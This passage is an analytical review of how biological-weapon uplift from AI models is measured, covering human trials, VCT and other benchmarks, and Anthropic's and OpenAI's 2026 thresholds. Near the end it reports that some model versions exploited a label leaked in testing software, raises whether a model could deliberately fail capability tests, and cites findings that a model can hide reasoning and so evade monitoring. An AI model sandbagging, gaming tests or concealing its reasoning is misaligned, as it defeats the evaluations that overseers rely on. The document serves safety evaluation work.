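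The trial left out other obstacles. Participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy anything without attracting attention, or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during their sessions, they had only eight weeks, and as paid volunteers they were unlikely to be as persistent as terrorists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

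### The smaller laboratory studies

Anthropic had run a pilot study in 2024 with eight people, some using a version of Claude and some only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift from Claude on basic laboratory procedures. Both groups did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than many people thought.

The study had little chance of finding an effect. If the participants were split evenly, the result would have been significant only if all four people with Claude succeeded at a task and all four without it failed, which cannot happen when people without a model do well. Anthropic acknowledged that the study was very small and its procedures fairly basic, and helped fund a larger one through the Frontier Model Forum.

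OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot from Los Alamos, fits that description. Its participants were Los Alamos employees who had never done practical biology. Some had an AI reasoning model and the others had only the internet, and all tried a standard exercise in modifying harmless bacteria. The researchers recorded which stages people completed and watched how they worked with the model, the equipment and one another. Hong and colleagues describe the hands-on studies before theirs, including this one and Anthropic's, as very small, short or both.

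### Much larger effects at a computer

The results differ when novices work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks. The team came mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio.

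| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | Not given here |
| SecureBio's human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% on average |
| SecureBio's molecular biology test | Not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% for the best |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given here | Not given here |

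Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a very large effect. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. This comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

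The exception was long-form virology, a design task on which people did no better with models than without them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave all the participants the key scientific paper. If so, much of a model's help with such a task comes from finding the right source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

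Righetti had suspected in 2024 that a person working with a model might do better than the model alone, which would make exam scores an underestimate. Here, the model alone usually did better. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored about half as much as the best model alone. They sometimes overruled a model that was right, or failed to get its best answer. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%.

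Most participants gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Many of the questions were ordinary biology that a model should be willing to answer, so this does not show that the safeguards failed.

The two large studies appear to conflict. Hong and colleagues estimate a benefit of about 1.4 times per task, while Zhang and colleagues find one of about 3.5 times. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The studies did differ in their participants and in how they measured success, but the most plausible explanation is that the tasks were different. A novice can complete a written question by copying down a correct answer, but in the laboratory they must also carry it out, notice what went wrong and try again.

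Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial, with a ratio of 2.53, fits this pattern, since its participants also only had to write something. Such results are somewhat circular, because a model that does well on an exam will raise the exam score of anyone who consults it. A trial that uses exam questions therefore shows that people can get the knowledge out of the model, but not that the knowledge helps them make progress toward a weapon.

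*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that the benefit may depend on what the user already knows. Someone from a neighbouring field could use a model to fill a few gaps and would be better than a novice at spotting its mistakes. SecureBio thinks the first people to misuse AI in this way will probably be those who were almost capable of it already. None of these trials included such people. Hong and colleagues found no effect of previous experience, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work.

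### What a trial adds to a score, and when it arrives

Until Hong and colleagues' trial, nobody could use what people did in a laboratory to check whether a high score meant a model was dangerous. In the trial, models that beat virologists on VCT gave beginners modest help at most. This suggests that models which pose little danger can pass even a hard test, so a pass should raise the estimated risk by less than the experts' low score would imply.

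At the average attendance of 37 sessions, the participants alone spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the result was still imprecise. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 1,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise of 1.4 times from 6.6%. Using easier tasks or counting the steps people complete would reduce those numbers, but the trial would then measure less directly whether someone could finish the job.

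The trial was also late. Anthropic had added its safeguards to Claude Opus 4 the month before the first session, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with its High rating three weeks after it. By the time the results came out in February 2026, both companies had newer models. Ho and Berg had suggested running laboratory trials about every six months. The analysis and writing for this trial took about that long after the last session, so even on that schedule developers would always be reading about an earlier generation of models.

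How much the delay matters depends on the result. If a trial had shown that a model greatly helped beginners, the finding would almost certainly apply to its stronger successors too. As a reader of SecureBio's post pointed out, the only question left would be whether the safeguards worked. A finding of little or no help can't be relied on after the next major improvement. Hong and colleagues' trial found little or no help from models that were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, so it can't be used to declare a model released in 2026 safe.

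Researchers also can't yet use the trial to estimate uplift from a score. Participants switched freely between models from three companies, so one model's VCT score can't be matched with the success of the people who used it. A trial designed for that purpose would give different groups models with clearly different scores. One group could use an old model that does badly on VCT, and the only added cost would be for the extra participants.

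A much cheaper test could use existing data. Hong and colleagues kept the participants' conversations with the models, including those in which a model recommended the wrong DNA sequence or supplies. Researchers could give each new model the same requests and count how many of the old mistakes it still makes. A model that avoided most of them might not have helped more people complete the task, since they could have failed at the next step. But the count would be based on problems that beginners had in the lab, and developers could get it before releasing a model.

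## 2026: what the scores decide in current system cards

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their best models as able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and relied on safeguards to keep the risk low. A multiple-choice score might still help them decide whether a smaller, cheaper model needed the same safeguards, and whether their best models had reached the next level of danger, at which they could help experts make new kinds of biological weapons.

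### Anthropic's last rule-out tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, so the open question was whether it needed ASL-4. A model would need ASL-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic explained in the system card that most of its tests could only help rule out this risk, so a test was of little use once a model had passed it.

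By that standard, most of the multiple-choice tests were saturated. Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% on VCT, more than twice the virologists' average, and outscored people on every part of LAB-Bench except FigQA. Its 90.7% on ProtocolQA is well above the roughly 80% at which OpenAI's and xAI's models had levelled off. Unless Opus 4.5 had memorised the public answers, this is evidence that faulty questions were not holding those models back. Anthropic showed its model ten worked examples first, which may explain part of the difference.

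Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached ASL-4, but found this "less clear" than it would have liked. Elsewhere in the same card, it still described current models as "significantly far away" from the threshold. It was unsure partly because experts in one trial wrote better protocols with Opus 4.5 than with earlier models. Much of its doubt also came from not knowing enough about state weapons programmes to say what help would matter to them, which no exam score could settle.

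In February 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its automated tests for ASL-4 were "largely saturated" and no longer helped rule anything out. It dropped LAB-Bench and the private questions on biological weapons from its list of safety tests but kept VCT, on which Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%.

Anthropic relied mainly on trials and red-teaming for the decision. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to devise new biological workflows. Those with Claude did about twice as well as those with only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that the threshold would be met only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. STREAM asks for this kind of advance commitment, although Anthropic made it for a trial rather than an exam. The experts who graded the plans did not broadly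 judge any of them highly creative or likely to succeed.

### CB-1, CB-2 and an overall judgment of risk

The same month, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the company's earlier weapons thresholds with new ones that cover only chemical and biological weapons.

CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold, but it covers only known types of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

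The larger change was in how Anthropic uses thresholds. Under the old policy, it mainly had to decide whether a model had crossed one, because that determined the model's safeguards. Under the new policy, it plans to publish a report on all its models every three to six months, in which it weighs their capabilities against their safeguards and judges the overall risk. It makes that judgment twice, once for the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose, and once for the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

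Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of these, appeared in February. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty.

If a model already has the safeguards that CB-1 calls for, whether it has crossed CB-1 matters much less, and Anthropic may discuss the question in less detail. That seems reasonable, but the overall judgment then depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, the remaining risk probably depends more on the other 1% than on whether the model scores 48% or 59% in virology. A reader who wants to check Anthropic's judgment needs to know how people could get around the filters, and Anthropic redacted parts of that discussion for public safety.

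Anthropic included VCT in the risk report only "to measure trend", because all its models in the comparison beat the virologists, who scored 22.1%. One table lists 48.3% for Opus 4.6, which has ASL-3 safeguards, and 39.7% for the models with only ASL-2 safeguards. Both scores are far above the expert baseline, so the baseline can't be used to tell which models get stricter safeguards.

It is also unclear which model scored 39.7%. Anthropic attributed the score to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in the Opus 4.6 card it attributed the same score to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model with ASL-3 safeguards. If the second attribution is right, the figure is in the wrong column.

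Automated tests still had one practical use. Since releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for any model of similar or greater general capability, which it judges by results on automated tests. It saves the expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, which might be safe with weaker safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, has ASL-2 safeguards, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 has ASL-3. A low score can help place a small model in the ASL-2 group, and low scores are the easiest to interpret on these tests. But Anthropic did not publish a cutoff score between the two groups.

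### Why Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above Opus 5

Anthropic's next major card, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, put the red-teaming and two trials with people ahead of the automated tests, reversing the order used for Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an independent summary of the card, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, because it over-engineered its proposals and was poor at judging what was feasible. In a trial on virology protocols, participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. *Section 2*, a more detailed page of the same summary, gives the model's VCT score as 57.4%, nine points above Opus 4.6.

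Two later models scored close to that figure. Claude Mythos 5, whose system card Anthropic published in June, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in July. Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, scored only 47%.

By then Anthropic had renamed the pass marks. Up to Opus 4.6 it had called 22.1% on VCT a threshold, but in the Opus 5 card it calls the same score a benchmark of "notable capability". The new name is more accurate, because nobody had shown that a model became dangerous at that score. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already outscored the virologists in February 2025, so by July 2026 it was no longer notable for a new model to pass the mark.

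Opus 5 also reached the 80% mark on both long-form virology tasks, scoring 80.2% and 87.2%. It scored below the lower of two marks on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic reported the highest score by any version of the model on each test. This is a cautious way to estimate what a model can do, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which makes small differences between models harder to interpret.

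Opus 5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on most of the automated tests, but Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model for the purposes of CB-2.

| Evidence | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 56% | 59% |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences, working alone | Slightly lower median scores | Slightly higher median scores |
| The same task with eight earlier attempts and their marks to learn from | Slightly better on all measures but one | Better on one measure |
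| Predicting which variants of a harmless gene-therapy virus will assemble | Matched or beaten by Opus 5 | Equal or better in every condition |
| Running a protein-design project for 24 hours | All 30 designs, ranked and checked | 17 unranked designs in one run, none in the other |

The three-point difference in VCT scores amounts to about ten of the 322 questions that OpenAI uses, so it could easily be chance.

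The protein-design project mattered more. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 finished the project. In one run, Opus 5 stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins partway through. In the other, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Both times it spent too long checking its own work. Anthropic had seen the same behavior elsewhere, including cases where the model spent hours debugging a system for verifying results it did not yet have.

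Opus 5 did well on short, well-defined tasks but failed at a long project. That result is better evidence about CB-2 than an exam score, because a weapons programme would be a long project with no answer key.

However, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 only once and an early version of Opus 5 only twice. If each model had a 50% chance of finishing, there would still be a one in eight chance that Mythos 5 would succeed and Opus 5 would fail twice. Opus 5's failure also looks partly fixable. CB-2 is about what a well-resourced team could do with the model, and someone on that team could notice that the model was stuck and tell it to stop checking. Anthropic ran the project without such a person, and it acknowledges that even expert researchers find it hard to get the most out of a model.

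The ranking affected how much testing Opus 5 got. Because Anthropic judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5, it ran only automated tests, with no red-teaming and no trials with people. It set aside the exam scores, which put Opus 5 level with its best model or slightly ahead and would have strengthened the case for testing it with people. Anthropic may well have been right about the two models, but three runs are weak grounds for skipping the tests it otherwise trusts most.

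The safeguards did not depend on any of this, because Anthropic was already treating Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model overall than Opus 5, as having reached CB-1. Opus 5 got the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8.

### An outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 a group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but criticized how Anthropic had come to that conclusion.

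The conclusion depended mostly on red-teamers' finding that the model lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and a good sense of when its technical advice was reliable. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts might have been involved, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Several of the automated tests had human comparison groups many times larger, including the RNA task, which has results from 57 specialists.

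A panel's small size matters more when the result is close. If one expert in five would notice a danger that the others missed, a panel of three would include no such expert about half the time (0.8³), and a panel of ten about 11% of the time. Including such an expert would help only if the company listened to a lone dissenter, which is not guaranteed.

The reviewers also suspected that the RNA task understated what the model could do. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which cost about $50. A specialist in the field earns perhaps $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Money may not be the right way to compare them, since a model can do in minutes what takes a person hours. But Anthropic could settle whether the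 task understated the model's ability by publishing how the score changes with a larger budget, as the reviewers suggest.

Their strongest objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks, such as those from models acting autonomously. It reports in the Mythos 5.1 card that METR's findings were consistent with one of its own assessments. Anthropic's earlier cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had included biological red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body.

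Outside assessment matters more when developers rely on expert judgment instead of exams. Anyone can compare a VCT score with the published baseline, but people outside the company can't check three experts' opinions because they can't read the conversations behind them. The reviewers asked for at least one independent assessor who could see the unpublished evidence, put follow-up questions to Anthropic and publish a conclusion. They pointed out that SecureBio had already done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

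They also wanted new automated tests, because careful expert review may become too slow as models improve. They said Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI gave question sets a more formal role in 2026 than Anthropic did. It ran four tests for its High level, two multiple-choice and two free-text, all on laboratory troubleshooting or tacit knowledge. It compared each score with a published "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores.

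OpenAI was still adjusting its thresholds in 2026. In April, it compared GPT-5.5's VCT score with the virologists' average of 22.1%. By July, it was using 31%, its estimate of the 80th percentile among the same virologists (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored 55.5%, above both thresholds.

In September OpenAI published the results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Format | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
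|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Multiple-response | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge test | Multiple-choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Free text | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA | Free text | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

TroubleshootingBench is OpenAI's own test. Scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves, changed them if they came from a publication, and added realistic errors for the model to find. The 156 questions are therefore harder to look up than those in ProtocolQA. OpenAI based the threshold on the scores of 12 experts, so it depends on roughly the second- or third-best score.

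OpenAI describes the threshold for three of the tests as the 80th percentile of expert scores, though as recently as April it called the 54% on ProtocolQA a consensus score. For the tacit knowledge test, it uses the experts' consensus score of 80%, although it had earlier reported an 80th percentile of 63%. Astra would narrowly pass at that lower threshold without any adjustment for refusals.

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat it as High. GPT-5.6 had exceeded the same three, and OpenAI treated it the same way. But OpenAI believes that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. Retiring them would leave one test that Astra passes and one that it fails. OpenAI does not say how many of the four a model has to pass, so readers can't tell what passing one of two would mean.

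TroubleshootingBench is also not obviously saturated. OpenAI's main reason in July for calling it saturated was that Sol had scored slightly below GPT-5.5, but that difference could have been noise. Sol and Astra both scored about 48%, and a better model should be able to score higher unless roughly half of the questions are faulty. Ho and Berg made the same objection when Anthropic called VCT saturated in 2025.

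A low score on these tests alone probably could not have changed Astra's rating. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High since ChatGPT agent, and it names laboratory studies as the evidence that might change its conclusion. The scores may have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, the cheaper models released with Sol. These two models were the first smaller members of an OpenAI model family to get a High rating in any category. Both exceeded the VCT threshold, and Terra scored higher than Sol on the tacit knowledge test.

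In April OpenAI had also decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models on a set of biochemistry tests would call for further investigation. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, only 1.35 points above its predecessor. A threshold like this can detect a sudden jump, but not the gradual gains that Anthropic called frog-boiling.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. If a model refuses an exam question, the testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly, and an attacker who gets round the refusal might get the correct answer. OpenAI therefore counts each refusal as a correct answer.

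Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. Its ordinary score is 60%. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 80%. Leaving out the refused questions gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. SecureBio used this last method in its own tests of Astra.

The choice of scoring method decided whether Astra passed the tacit knowledge test. Of the 60 questions, it answered 38 correctly and refused or only partly answered about 16. The threshold was 48, so Astra fails on its ordinary score but passes easily on its adjusted one. Leaving out the 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also a pass. OpenAI's conclusion therefore holds if Astra would have done nearly as well on those questions as on the rest, even if it didn't know every answer it withheld.

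The adjusted score counts refusals as correct, so it is a sensible upper limit for one model but a poor way to compare two. On a 100-question test, one model might answer 70 questions correctly and refuse 5, while its successor answers 60 correctly and refuses 25. The adjusted score would rise from 75% to 85%, even if the successor knew no more and was only more cautious. OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training. Astra's unadjusted scores on VCT, TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA are all within about two points of those reported for Sol.

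The better solution is to test a helpful-only version. Anthropic includes such versions when it looks for a model's highest score. OpenAI does the same for its Critical level, but its overview of the High tests relies on the adjustment. Scores with safeguards on are still useful to customers, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page about a later model, gives most of its general benchmark scores that way. On a test of hazardous knowledge, however, leaving safeguards on could make a capable model appear to lack that knowledge.

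### New tests for the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical level, like CB-2, is about novel threats. A model reaches it if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI assesses this mainly with tests of biological design, and none of the tests is multiple-choice.

For Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three older tests, and its reasons show that a test can fail even when scores are far below the maximum. In one of the two tests it dropped, the model had to pick which of five similar proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that exactly one always would, but some versions of Astra worked this out from a label OpenAI had left in the testing software.

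That leak could have made the test worthless. A model that knows one of five answers is right can guess it 20% of the time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Under that rule, random guessing would score 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), above the thresholds OpenAI used in April (50%) and July (30%). Astra scored 0%, so there was no false alarm.

In the other retired test, models designed DNA sequences and a second AI model judged them. OpenAI expected that it would become hard to tell whether models scored higher because they were better at biology or because they reproduced the second model's mistakes.

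In the three new tests, the model has to predict unpublished measurements from real experiments. The first test concerns how small changes affect the function of a human protein, the second how viruses and host cells interact, and the third how viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside their hosts. The remaining older test is about variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. OpenAI chose subjects that are only indirectly related to weapons, which makes the tests safer to run but the results harder to interpret.

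Astra missed all four thresholds. On the protein test it scored 0.40 out of 1, against a threshold of 0.60. On the gene-therapy test it scored 0.528, almost the same as Sol, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI admits that thresholds for the new tests are difficult to set. It chose preliminary values after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. OpenAI published these thresholds while models still scored below them, which it had not done with the tacit knowledge test in 2024.

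SecureBio's tests of Astra suggest that longer tasks now show progress that knowledge questions don't. Astra scored 57.8% on VCT, the highest result SecureBio had seen, but was level with Sol on the test about human pathogens and six points lower on World-Class Biology. A developer that looked only at question sets might have concluded that little had changed since July. On a task that required rebuilding published AI models for biology, however, a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Versions of Astra were also the first models SecureBio had tested that could produce workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power.

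OpenAI relies on low scores to keep Astra below Critical, so it matters whether the model could fail on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, found that Astra can do much more reasoning than Sol without writing it down, and has more control over what it does write. It concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed. To check whether a low biology score is genuine, testers often look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it held back. If a model can hide that reasoning, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.
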